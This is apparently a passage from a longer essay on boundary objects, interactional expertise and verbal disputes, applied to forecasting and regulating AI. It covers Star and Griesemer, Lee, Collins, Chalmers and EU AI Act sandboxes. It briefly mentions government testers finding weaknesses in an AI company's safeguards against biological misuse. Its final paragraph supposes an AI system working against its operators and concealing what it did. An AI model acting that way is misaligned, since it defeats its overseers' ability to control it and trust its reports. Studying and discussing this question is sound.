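Star and Griesemer were revising an account of science by Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law, in which a scientist gains authority by persuading other people that they can get what they want only through the scientist's project. Callon and Latour called the persuasion *interessement*, and Law called the resulting position an "obligatory point of passage". Callon's example was a group of marine biologists who told the fishermen of St Brieuc Bay, in France, that the bay's scallops would recover only if the biologists first found out how young scallops attach themselves.

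Star and Griesemer compare this model to a funnel, and object that it describes events from the viewpoint of whoever is at the narrow end. At the museum, several people were each trying to make themselves indispensable. Collectors who wanted scientific recognition had to follow Grinnell's rules, Grinnell needed Alexander's approval for his expeditions, and Alexander needed the university to house her museum. Unless one of them could coerce the others, each had to leave the others' interests intact. Star and Griesemer therefore describe a many-to-many arrangement, in which boundary objects let several such efforts coexist.

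Star and Griesemer have much better evidence for this from the people who ran the museum than from those lower down. The university's archives kept the letters of Alexander and Grinnell, while the records of other participants were scattered, and Star and Griesemer admit that their account has a "managerial bias". The trapper Knowles, for example, appears only through Alexander's complaints. She wrote that she was holding on to him a little longer in the hope of a panther and some coyotes, so she could evidently do without him. The study includes no letter from Knowles, so readers can't tell whether he could also do without her. Isto Huvila, an information scholar, later argued that boundary objects express the hegemony of one group, and the museum's records are not enough to rule that out.

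### Star's correction

Over the next twenty years, researchers in many fields took up the term, usually to mean anything that different people interpret differently. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star objected that interpretive flexibility was only one of three components of the original idea. The second was the structure of the groups' information needs and joint work. The third was the movement between the loose, shared version of the object and the precise versions that people tailor to their own use. Star thought writers often confused this movement with flexibility.

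On the maps of California, flexibility means that a collector sees trails where a biologist sees life zones. Movement means that people use one version of the map to change another. If a biologist is unsure where a life zone ends, she has to pick a place on the collectors' map where somebody can go and set traps. The records of the catch may then lead her to move the edge of the zone on her own map.

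An object that groups can use in their own ways does not necessarily help them work together. Star and Griesemer mention an American expedition to Mongolia, which found that local people valued the same fossil beds as the palaeontologists did. The local people used the fossils for divination, dissolved and drank them, and guarded the beds against the scientists. Both groups recognised the fossils and had their own uses for them, but they had no joint work to do, so by Star's later account the fossils were not a boundary object.

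Star thought that boundary objects arise when people with different interests have a specific need to work together, according to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, part of an online guide to the concept. She also denied that the concept is useful at every scale. Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* gives her example of the flag, which many people interpret in different ways. Star found it uninteresting to call the flag a boundary object for that reason, and preferred to study the networks of people whose work it connects, such as those who make and distribute flags.

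In a passage quoted by Samuel Moore, who studies academic publishing, Star wrote that administrators or regulators often try to control the movement between the loose and precise versions of a boundary object, and especially to "standardize and make equivalent" the two. If the university had ordered everyone at the museum to use the life-zone map, amateurs would have had to guess at categories they did not understand, while using only the road map would have left out Grinnell's theory. In Star's account, a boundary object that is standardized this way becomes a standard or a piece of infrastructure. People who do not fit the standard end up in categories such as "none of the above", and they may then create new boundary objects.

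Not all standards are harmful. Grinnell's rules, for example, were standards that fixed how people recorded an animal and left each group free to decide what to use it for. Regulators who write a number into law may come closer to imposing the single map, because people then have to treat the number as the danger itself.

### Telling a boundary object from a vague word

Star and Griesemer did not write a checklist, but the 1989 definition and the 2010 correction imply five questions.

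1. *Which groups need the object, and for what joint task?* At the museum, collectors had to supply animals that biologists could analyze. If no task would suffer without the object, the groups may only be using the same word.
2. *Can the groups tell that they mean the same thing?* A collector and a biologist could both point to the specimen with a given number, whatever each thought of it.
3. *Does each group have a more precise version for its own work?* The amateurs had road maps and the biologists had life zones.
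4. *Do people move between the shared version and the precise ones?* New records should alter the biologists' maps, and gaps in the maps should alter where collectors go.
5. *Do the groups follow common rules for making or recording it?* Without Grinnell's instructions, the museum would have had a room full of skins and no idea where most of them came from.

The list omits flexibility of meaning because vague words have it too. Everyone at the museum valued "nature", and the word no doubt helped Grinnell make friends in the conservation movement. But a collector could not use it to decide where to stop, and nobody could use it to find an error in a map. "California" had a border, and both the road maps and the life zones stopped there.

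Stoytcheva points out that an object that joins two groups may fail to join a third, and may stop working as the groups' needs change. Whether training compute, AGI, time horizons or scenarios are boundary objects therefore depends on who is using them and for what, and can change over time.

### When there are no common rules yet

Critics have also focused most on the question of common rules. Charlotte Lee, who studies how people collaborate using documents and computers, argued in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (2007) that "boundary object" had become a catch-all for anything that passes between groups. She pointed out that the concept relies heavily on standards. Repositories have standard indexes, forms are standard by definition, and even an atlas relies on agreed ways of measuring and drawing. The concept therefore leaves out groups that are working together for the first time and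 have no standards to rely on.

Other researchers had already found so-called boundary objects that did not work. Beth Bechky, for example, studied a company that made equipment for the semiconductor industry. The engineers understood their own drawings, but the workers who assembled the machines found them too abstract, and the two groups needed conversation or an actual part to sort out the misunderstandings. For Lee, such a drawing is not a boundary object, because a boundary object is supposed to satisfy the information needs of every group that uses it.

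Lee studied a natural history museum that was designing a travelling exhibition about dogs. She spent more than 200 hours with the designers between December 2001 and March 2003 and collected over a thousand pages of notes, documents and photographs. The team's educators, exhibit designers, builder and scientific curators were not used to working together on anything so large. Lee calls the things they used boundary negotiating artifacts and distinguishes five kinds.

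Self-explanation artifacts are private working notes, such as the table one educator used to organise the material for her section. People make inclusion artifacts to get an idea accepted. For example, an exhibit designer called Martin (all names are pseudonyms) sketched a small theatre that would display objects from dog myths and legends. The educators, who were behind schedule, discouraged him from presenting it. He waited until the curators complained again that the exhibition had too little about culture, then presented the sketch. The curators persuaded the rest of the team to accept it.

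Compilation artifacts align two groups long enough to pass on information. For example, an exhibit designer and an educator made a table showing the graphic designers which picture belonged on which label. Borrowed artifacts are things that one group takes from another and uses in a way their makers did not expect. When the builder could not get anyone to tell him what he would have to build, he cut up the educators' outline, the floor plan and the concept sketches, and glued the pieces together, one sheet for each exhibit.

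Structuring artifacts, which set out how the whole should be organised, caused the worst conflicts. The curators wrote a long text that they saw as the plan of the exhibition, but the educators treated it as source material that they had a professional duty to shorten and simplify. One curator was stunned to find whole concepts missing. Martin then drew a concept map, a diagram of linked bubbles, partly so that designers could make the important ideas stand out. The curators used it to rearrange the topics, so the educators had to revise labels they had already written. The map had almost no effect on how the exhibition looked, because the graphic designers never saw it and most exhibits went into kiosks of two standard designs.

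The curators' text had a great deal of interpretive flexibility, which caused the trouble. Each side could work from the same document for some time without discovering that the other had a different idea of what it was. The fixed number of kiosk styles shaped the result more than the diagram did.

Lee's distinction between boundary objects and negotiating artifacts is less sharp than her labels suggest. She says the table for the graphic designers came very close to being a boundary object but was not one, because its makers invented the headings as they went along and had to explain how to read it. Yet Grinnell also had to teach his system, and he wrote to Alexander that it seemed complex at first reading. If a boundary object has to pass between groups without explanation, the museum's forms may not have qualified in their early years either. Lee herself expects the two kinds of object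 to lie along a continuum from routine to unfamiliar work, and suggests that a negotiating artifact may later become a boundary object. She studied only one project, so that sequence remains a conjecture, but she watched the arguments as they happened, whereas Star and Griesemer had to work from what managers had kept.

Groups that forecast AI are more like Lee's designers than Grinnell's collectors, because they share few rules and have no director who could impose any.

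### AI sandboxes: two proposals from 2026

Researchers at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology have applied the concepts of trading zones and boundary objects to AI regulation. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox for testing AI systems under supervision. The Act's requirements are general, and the technical standards meant to make them specific have been slow to arrive.

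*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI system and the legal requirements as the boundary objects. An engineer has to build the system, a lawyer to assess it and a manager to run it. One person reads a requirement as a specification and another as an obligation. For example, a small company that makes recruitment software must show that its product is robust, fair and open to human oversight, and would work out with the authority how much of each is enough.

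The negotiating artifacts in this proposal are the tools and documents the parties use to settle on a meaning. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues discuss a machine-readable file in which each party writes down its requirements and tests, dashboards that present the same results differently to engineers and officials, and the report that closes a company's time in the sandbox. They suggest that the parties are settling on a meaning if successive versions of the file change less and less. But a file can also stop changing because the weaker party has given up, and the record of changes alone would not show this.

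Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because it gives the parties room to work out what a requirement should mean. If standards became too detailed too soon, the result would be what they call premature closure, and companies would tick boxes when they might otherwise have thought about the system. This resembles Star's warning about administrators. However, a company that faces fines may value the uncertainty less than a researcher does. The argument is conceptual and untested, and they acknowledge that the usefulness of these concepts in regulation is still to be determined. Some of them also helped design the tool that provides one of their two main examples.

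*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* describes an attempt to build such a tool. The tool offers a catalogue of tests, runs the ones the user selects, displays the results on a shared dashboard and writes a report. The parties need to discuss the results because, for example, a system that recognises objects with 99% accuracy may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for detecting pedestrians from a driverless car.

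The team revised the tool over three rounds. They first described the concept to ten people at a technology conference. Only the technical ones really understood it, so the team planned a simpler route for regulators. They then showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival in Cannes and to 60 at a workshop that included national authorities. These users said that many companies would need only lighter checks, and that some could not tell which legal category their system fell into. The team added checklists and a questionnaire about the system, then demonstrated the new version to about 70 people, who liked it.

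This is useful evidence about whether people can follow the tool, and the complaint from non-technical users in the first round led to a real change. But it is weak evidence that the tool helps people negotiate. The team analysed its own notes on opinions people gave in informal discussions after demonstrations, and confidentiality agreements prevented it from publishing quotations. It has not yet tried the tool in a working sandbox, and leaves that to future studies.

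A trial would have to include a disagreement. People at a demonstration have little reason to argue, because they have no product to defend or law to enforce. Suppose the recruitment company believes its software is fair because it selects men and women at equal rates, and the authority objects that it rejects older applicants. Researchers could then see whether the company changes its tests, whether the authority changes its reading of the law, and whether the dashboard influenced either of them.

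## Interactional expertise: learning the other field's language

A new language takes years to form, and most groups that work together never create one. In 2007, Collins and colleagues classified the ways groups cooperate across a language gap, including pidgins and creoles, by whether the groups merge or stay distinct and whether they cooperate freely or under coercion.

| | Mostly voluntary | Mostly coerced |
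|---|---|---|
| **The groups merge** | Inter-language: chemists and biologists who became biochemists | Subversive: computer users who took up Microsoft Windows |
| **The groups stay distinct** | Fractionated: collectors and biologists at the Berkeley museum | Enforced: the rowers and masters of a Roman galley |

In the subversive cell, one group's way of working spreads without orders until people have little choice but to learn it, as happened with Windows. Galley slaves are an example of the enforced cell. They learn just enough to respond to punishment and reward, and may not even know that they are moving a ship.

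In the fractionated cell, the groups share only part of their ways of life. One way they can work together is through boundary objects, because people can share a thing, such as a numbered specimen, without sharing a language. The other is for members of one group to learn the other group's language without learning to do its work, which Collins calls interactional expertise.

A collaboration can also move from one cell to another, or contain a second arrangement, according to the abstract of the 2007 paper in Cardiff University's *Publications*. For example, economists and engineers at an AI company might cooperate freely while the company obeys a regulator.

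### Ambassadors, recruits and contractors

In 2017 Collins and colleagues added four arrangements to the scheme. They illustrated three with the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that physicists detect by measuring tiny changes in distance. Collins had studied these physicists for decades.

When the physicists saw a possible signal, they wanted to alert astronomers, who could point telescopes at its source. To agree on rules for these alerts, the physicists needed to know how astronomers think, so they sent a few of their own members to spend time with astronomers. Collins and colleagues call these people ambassadors. An ambassador learns the other group's thinking well enough to predict how it would react to a proposal, but does not translate every term. In a December 2016 email, one physicist told the group that its astronomer partners would prefer more alerts to fewer.

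Referred experts move in the other direction, as some astrophysicists did when they joined the gravitational-wave community and brought what they had learned in their old field. Both arrangements were temporary. Once the physicists had detected gravitational waves, their work began to merge with astronomy, and Collins and colleagues expected the language gap to disappear.

The third arrangement is a specified deliverable, which Collins and colleagues place in the enforced cell. A contractor can install a seismometer of a given sensitivity at a given spot without knowing that physicists will use its readings to discard data spoiled by ground tremors. This works only if the buyer can describe the whole job in advance. Collins's group at Cardiff hired a software firm to write a program for its experiments and expected the firm to adjust the program as it came to understand the research. The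 firm built what the contract described and charged extra for changes, so the group hired a programmer of its own. Collins and colleagues conclude that when a team cannot specify the expertise it needs, it should absorb that expertise instead of buying it.

The fourth arrangement Collins and colleagues add is multidisciplinary assembly, in which many specialists each deliver a part and none of them understands the whole. A manager would still have to fit the parts together, and would need interactional expertise in every discipline involved. Funders tend to assume that the parts will fit by themselves, but Collins and colleagues think this will hardly ever happen. They reached this view by reasoning, since they had examples of the other three arrangements but none of this one.

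A report on the future of AI could fail in this way. Suppose a ministry commissions a capability forecast from an engineer and a growth forecast from an economist, and prints them together. The engineer's date is for the first system that passes a test. The economist takes it as the year when firms can buy such a system for less than a worker's wage. Both chapters may be competent, but the growth figures start several years too early, and nobody is responsible for catching the error.

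### What a fluent outsider can do

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) trace the idea of interactional expertise to an argument about whether a mind needs a body to learn a language. A community's language grows out of what its members do and would die out without those activities, but they argue that one person can learn it through talk alone. Their first example was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth and spoke fluently about a world she could hardly act in. They admit that Sacks was writing for another purpose, which makes his account unreliable evidence.

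From this they conjecture that someone who has only learned to talk about a field could, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. The claim is hard to test because a person who fails may not have had enough exposure to the field, and a person who passes may have picked up some practice.

Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, illustrates the level of expertise they have in mind. LIGO was about to rely on detectors four kilometres long, and Collins, drawing on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, said the team had not done enough research on noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level required, and that the extra length would supply the remaining sensitivity.

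Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for increasing the light in the detector. It had not, although the large machines would need it. He then asked whether a different configuration might bring new sources of noise. Barish, the director, said "of course", but thought it would be "technical" noise, which takes hard work to remove but does not threaten the design. Collins could not have built a detector or done the mathematics, but he found an assumption in Barish's argument and got him to defend it.

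### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with the Imitation Game, which resembles Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge from the group under study sends written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the group and answers naturally, and the other pretends to belong. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has learned to talk like a member of the group.

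Collins took the test himself. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a United Press International report, an expert set seven questions about gravitational waves, and nine researchers in the field compared Collins's answers with a physicist's. Seven of the researchers were unsure which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

Nine judges is a small sample, and the conditions helped him. Collins and Evans say that the organisers barred mathematical questions, left out personal ones (such as who had supervised his doctorate) and edited the answers to remove signs of style. He had also spent nearly a decade among the physicists. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* (2008), a review of Collins and Evans's book on expertise, objects to generalising from this single case. Collins and Evans do not require people to pass the game to count as interactional experts. They suggest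 that researchers ask themselves which questions they would fail.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) ran a larger version in *The Modified Imitation Game*. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a street at traffic lights and describe their thoughts aloud. Each person did this twice, once truthfully and once pretending to be in the other group, which produced 32 descriptions. The sighted speakers had little contact with blind people.

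The 221 judges then decided whether each description was genuine. They were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who help blind people to get around. Arsal and colleagues used a statistic called sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), to measure how well each group could tell genuine descriptions from imitations. H is the share of genuine descriptions that the judges accept as genuine, F is the share of imitations that they accept as genuine, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

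| Judges | Blind speaker or sighted pretender? | Sighted speaker or blind pretender? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

These differences are smaller than they may look. A judge with no bias towards either answer would be right about 68% of the time at a sensitivity of 0.94 and about 59% at 0.44.

Sighted people imitated blind people badly enough for blind judges to notice, which fits the theory. Arsal and colleagues had also predicted that sighted judges would do no better than chance at spotting blind people pretending to be sighted, since blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, but the judges did better than chance. Length may have given some pretenders away, because the genuine blind descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184.

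The specialists' result matters most for people who work alongside another field. Half of the specialists had at least 13 years' experience, yet as a group they were not significantly better than the other sighted judges at spotting sighted pretenders (p = 0.076). The study included only 39 specialists, so it could have missed a modest advantage. But years of professional contact with a group may teach less of its language than one would expect, and an economist who advises an AI company once a month has far less contact than these specialists.

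### People who moved

Some of the best evidence that such contact changes researchers' work comes from laboratories outside AI. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes several scholars who joined research teams. Erik Fisher, a humanist in an engineering laboratory, kept asking the researchers how they made decisions. His questions led one of them to reconsider a key compound and try a related one, which gave a higher yield and fouled the instruments less.

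The psychologist Michael Gorman supervised a student jointly with Groves, a materials scientist. Groves later told him that thinking about a social goal related to heart disease had kept the team working on a hard problem that eventually led to a patent application. Gorman had spent only parts of two years on the project and almost certainly could not have passed as a materials scientist. The visitors wrote these accounts themselves, and nobody compared their laboratories with similar ones that had no visitor. But the new compound is a definite change that the researcher could check, and Fisher did not need to know which compound would work.

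In AI, people have moved both ways. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, appointed the Duke University economist Ronnie Chatterji as its first chief economist in 2024, which makes him a referred expert in Collins's scheme. In 2025 he and other economists published a study of how people use ChatGPT. They used a language model to sort messages by purpose and found that more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work.

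Economists gained something from this, since no statistical office holds such records. But the gain came from access to the company's data, and OpenAI's engineers could in principle have supplied the same counts to the economists' specification. Better evidence of interactional expertise would be a test that engineers redesigned after an economist's question, as Fisher's researcher changed the compound, or an economic model that its author changed because of something learned from the engineers.

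Geoffrey Irving is also a referred expert. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute's testers had found weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which it then fixed. But both sides were engineers, so the fixes are not evidence about the institute's harder language gap, which is between its engineers and the ministers they advise.

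The sandbox tool from Luxembourg also belongs in the fractionated cell, but with a boundary object instead of a shared language. Its designers have only demonstrated it so far.

### Fluent people can be wrong, or won over

Learning to talk like an engineer does not show whether the engineers' forecasts are right. Barish and Collins were in effect arguing about whether the large detectors would work. The detectors did find gravitational waves after a major upgrade, but nobody could have predicted that in 2000 from how well either man spoke the field's language. Collins later tried to apply his knowledge of physics to a question about data analysis, and disagreed with the physicists. Collins and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. They also warn against using the label "interactional expertise" to justify taking part in technical debates.

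Their more limited case for fluency is that it helps outsiders see which disputes insiders take seriously. Martin Weinel's study, which Cardiff University summarises, examined the South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision to keep the drug AZT from public hospitals that could have used it to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Mbeki had read scientific papers on the drug's toxicity, and presented the claims of a few maverick scientists as a serious contribution to the debate. Weinel blames this partly on Mbeki's knowledge having come only from reading, and says the consequences were tragic for tens of thousands of babies.

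That defence works best where a field has a settled view to learn. American Scientist (2008) objects that Collins and Evans's scheme suits a single undisputed specialty better than a question on which many specialties compete. Many specialties compete over AI forecasting. An official who spent a year among engineers would learn which objections engineers think are weak, including some that economists think are strong. She would understand the disagreement better but would still need evidence from outside both groups to settle it.

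A visitor to another field might also come home believing her hosts. Shannon Conley, a political scientist who spent three months in a Vancouver genetics laboratory, chose to "go native". The staff feared at first that she was looking for damaging information, but they began to trust her after she learned to copy DNA so well that her mentor photographed the result as an example for others. Their trust let her lead a meeting on responsible innovation, but such trust could also make a visitor reluctant to publish something that would embarrass the laboratory.

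Collins's experience is a partial reply, since he still challenged the physicists' director after years among them. But he was repeating another insider's doubts, and he had a university post to return to. An ambassador has similar safeguards, because her home group chose her and can question her reports, and the two groups can exchange ambassadors. A referred expert has fewer. An economist on an AI company's payroll depends on the company for both his salary and his information, and fluency does not protect him from that dependence.

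Even a neutral go-between can keep two groups from understanding each other. Rodrigo Ribeiro, whose work Cardiff University also summarises, studied interpreters who helped a Japanese steel company transfer technology to a Brazilian one. The interpreters kept relations cordial partly by preventing the two sides from confronting their conflicting beliefs. That is useful when the job is to make steel, but if an economist and an engineer disagree about when AI will replace workers, a go-between who smooths over the clash removes the best chance of finding out why they disagree.

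## Verbal disputes: when a shared word hides what is disputed

A shared word can hide a disagreement between two groups, and it can also start an argument between people who agree. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, introduces the problem with a story that the philosopher William James told in 1907. A man walks quickly round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Some people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel.

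James told them that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Once people make this distinction, James said, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute". Both sides had agreed all along about where the man and the squirrel were.

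### What makes a dispute verbal

Chalmers calls an argument over a sentence broadly verbal if the parties disagree about what some term in it means, and their argument arises wholly from that disagreement. A simpler definition would be that the two sides use one sentence to make two different claims, and neither rejects the other's claim. Chalmers thinks this leaves out some cases. In an example from his slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, one person says "I am flying" and another objects that she is not propelling herself through the air. If both take "fly" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, they are arguing over a single claim, and Chalmers supposes that the first speaker is wrong. But she is wrong only about English, since they agree about what is happening to her.

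Experts often defer to their field's usage in this way. An engineer who wins an argument by citing a glossary may be right about what the word means without anyone learning anything about AI.

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. If two astronomers know the same facts about Pluto and would agree on whether it is a planet if they agreed on what "planet" means, their dispute is verbal. Two other people might argue over the same sentence because one of them is wrong about Pluto's size. Their dispute would be factual, like one between people who agree on what "killed" means but disagree about whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy.

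Many disputes combine a verbal disagreement with a real one. Chalmers also briefly mentions verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. This may be a more serious problem than verbal disputes for fields that forecast AI, since people who appear to agree have no reason to check whether they mean the same thing.

### Barring the word

James could settle the squirrel dispute because "going round" has two meanings that are easy to state. Most words are harder to define, and people often cannot say what they mean by a term they use every day. Chalmers therefore proposes the method of elimination, a procedure that does not require a definition.

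1. Bar the disputed word, along with any words that everyone accepts as synonyms.
2. Using the words that are left, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth is part of what they were arguing over.
3. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence. If they find none, it was wholly verbal, unless the language has run out of words for what divides them.

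Chalmers gives a rough test for whether a new sentence is part of the old dispute. If the parties came to agree on whether the new sentence is true, they should also agree about the original one. This must not happen because the new sentence settles what the word means. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet might disagree over whether astronomers should respect tradition, but that disagreement fails the test because it is about how to use "planet".

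He tries the method on free will. One philosopher says that people could have free will even if earlier events determined everything they do, and another denies it. If they can't use the phrase "free will", they may still disagree about whether anyone would deserve blame in such a world, which is a real dispute. Or they may agree that people would keep a weak form of responsibility and lose a stronger one, in which case they were arguing only about how much responsibility the phrase implies.

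In a variant that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, the parties replace the barred word with numbered ones. "Freedom₁" might be the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They then ask what each kind is useful for. Chalmers doubts that, once people agree about both kinds, anything important depends on which one is really freedom. He suggests that they start with what they need the concept for and look for whatever meets that need.

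The method requires someone to judge whether the parties are also talking past each other about the new sentence. If that is unclear, they bar another word and try again. Chalmers calls the method a heuristic that uses clear cases to help with unclear ones.

Online discussions of AI have their own version of this method. *Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a post on the forum LessWrong by a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In the post's example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it does not. When they explain what they mean without the word "sound", Albert describes vibrations in the air and Barry describes the experience of hearing, so they have no disagreement.

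Yudkowsky also applies the technique to agreement. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, and would congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected without using that term, or words like "computers" and "think", they might find that they expected quite different things. Anyone who counts expert votes therefore risks counting people who expect different things as if they agreed.

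Yudkowsky is stricter than Chalmers. He warns people not to invent a new word for the barred one, as the subscript gambit deliberately does, and tells them to describe only what they could observe and the mechanisms behind it. This keeps people from bringing back the old confusion under a new name. The rule works badly for disputes about what is right, because two people who disagree may expect to observe exactly the same things.

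### Where words matter, and where they run out

Some arguments about words are worth having. Whether an act counts as murder, or a relationship as marriage, may be partly a question about a word, but the answer can change somebody's life. Chalmers gives a lighter example, a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two men may disagree only about what "argument" means, but they have to settle that to know whether he got what he paid for.

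The same applies to AI when a word appears in a law or a contract. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", so a company and a regulator who agree on every test result may still need a court to decide whether the phrase applies to a model. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" matter because people condemn whatever the words cover. Chalmers would call all these disputes verbal, but not *merely* verbal.

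The method also stops at what Chalmers calls bedrock. Suppose one philosopher thinks an act is right if it follows certain duties, and another thinks it is right if it has the best consequences. Barring "right" only moves their dispute to what people "ought" to do. If they bar "ought" as well, and then every other moral word, they may agree on everything they can still say about the act. Chalmers thinks they still have a real disagreement, not just a verbal one, about something too basic to put in simpler terms.

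His other examples of bedrock are consciousness and existence. Two people might agree about everything a mouse's brain and body do but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. He warns against often claiming that a dispute is bedrock. For example, if two people agree on everything else about an object but disagree about whether it is a car, their dispute is about the word "car".

This exception is the weakest part of the method, because a verbal dispute and a bedrock dispute look the same. In both, once the parties stop using the word, they cannot state any remaining disagreement. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to tell the two apart. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that once we know what a creature can detect, report and do, any further question about its consciousness is empty, whereas Chalmers thinks a real question remains. The method cannot settle their dispute,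 because they disagree about whether the exception applies to it.

### "AI capabilities are advancing very fast"

Chalmers takes most of his examples from philosophy, but his method also applies to common forecasting sentences such as "AI capabilities are advancing very fast". Suppose an evaluator of AI systems asserts this sentence, and an economist and a security scholar both deny it.

Evaluators use "capability" to mean success on set tasks under good conditions, with suitable tools, clear instructions and perhaps several attempts. Economists use it to mean what is profitable in production, which is close to the rule about cost and reliability that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents. Security scholars use it to mean what somebody can achieve against an opponent who is trying to prevent it.

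A single paper can use more than one of these meanings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes a definition that counts the tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, which is close to the evaluator's meaning. Elsewhere it explains an agent's capabilities as the control the agent can exercise over outcomes in a particular environment. This is closer to the security scholar's meaning, because the same system has less control where somebody resists it.

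The three speakers can now bar "capabilities" and "fast" and say what they had in mind. The figures here are invented.

| Speaker | The claim without the barred words |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Last year the best system completed 40 of our 100 test tasks, and this year it completed 80. |
| Economist | The share of office work that AI does for less than a worker would cost, including the cost of checking it, rose from 3% to 4%. |
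| Security scholar | Criminals broke into about as many well-defended networks this year as last year. |

All three claims could be true of the same year, and none of the speakers has a reason to reject the others' figures. If they stopped here, their dispute would be wholly verbal. The second step of the method is to look for something they still disagree about.

The evaluator and the economist will probably disagree about a sentence such as "Within three years of a system completing 80 of these tasks, firms will use AI for most work of the same type." The evaluator expects this. The economist doubts it, because someone has to check the output, the remaining 20 tasks may delay the rest, and firms take years to reorganise. They can state this disagreement without the word "capability", and both know what evidence would settle it.

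Whether this sentence is part of their original dispute or a new, related one depends on how the evaluator would respond to learning that firms had no use for the system. If she would withdraw her claim about fast progress, she was using "capability" to include a prediction about the economy, and the original dispute was partly about facts. If she would reply that capabilities had advanced anyway and that firms were slow, the original dispute was about the word, and the method has led her to a better question. She may not know her answer until somebody asks her.

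In *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a University of St Andrews thesis, Niklas Becker argues that people use the phrase "verbal dispute" both for talking past each other and for not really disagreeing. The evaluator and the economist are talking past each other, but they also really disagree. A mediator who noticed only the confusion over the word might end their discussion too early.

The security scholar and the evaluator still disagree about the effect of opponents. The evaluator's tasks may include breaking into practice networks that nobody is defending. The evaluator might predict that criminals who obtain the system will break into more real networks next year. The scholar might expect that they won't, because the companies that own the networks will use the same system to find the holes first. A higher score on the practice networks would not help settle this, since the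 test leaves out the defenders.

The economist and the security scholar both said no, but their agreement is partly verbal. The economist would change his mind if the system became cheaper, whereas the scholar might not care about the price. A government might be willing to pay a hundred times a worker's wage for one successful intrusion into a rival's power grid. A system that is useless to offices could therefore alarm the scholar while the economist still saw no progress. An official who recorded only that two of the three experts said no would miss this difference.

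"Very fast" needs the same treatment. The evaluator may be comparing this year's systems with last year's, the economist may be comparing AI with the slow payoff from electric power, and the scholar may be asking whether defenders can keep up. If they agree that the share of firms using AI for a given job will rise from 10% to 50% in six years, asking whether that is fast raises no further factual dispute. Forecasters who ask for a number and a date already do without the word.

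Some disagreement might remain even if all three accepted the same figures and forecasts. They could agree that a faster pace would make most people richer and raise the chance of a catastrophe by a stated amount, and still disagree about whether governments should slow it down. No test or market price will settle how much danger is worth accepting for a given gain, and this part of the dispute may be bedrock.

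The evaluator, the scholar and the economist don't have to agree on what capability really is. Chalmers advises asking what the concept is needed for. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs something like the evaluator's sense, because an attacker may have good tools and unlimited attempts, and also the scholar's, because defences may stop the attacker. Someone forecasting wages needs the economist's sense.

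### Agency

People also use "agency" in several ways. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, notes that the term has no universal definition even for humans. To an engineer, an AI agent is a model running in a loop. Until the job is done, the model chooses an action, a tool such as a web browser carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

Economists use "agent" in two other senses. In many of their models, an agent is anyone who chooses the option they most prefer within a budget. In work on delegation, an agent acts on behalf of somebody else, called the principal, as a lawyer does for a client. Economists study this relationship because an agent may have interests of its own and the principal can't watch everything it does. Engineers imply none of this when they call software an agent. A security scholar looks for an actor with intent, such as a hostile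 government, and may regard the software as that actor's weapon.

Suppose the three argue over whether an AI system that hackers used in an attack "has agency". If they drop the word, the engineer says the system took fifty steps in a row without a person approving each one, the economist says the hackers could not check everything it did for them, and the scholar says the hackers chose the target. All of this may be true of the same attack, but they may still disagree about whether such a system, given no hostile instructions by anyone, would sometimes work against the people running it and conceal what it had done. This is probably the most important question, and nobody raised it while they were arguing about agency.

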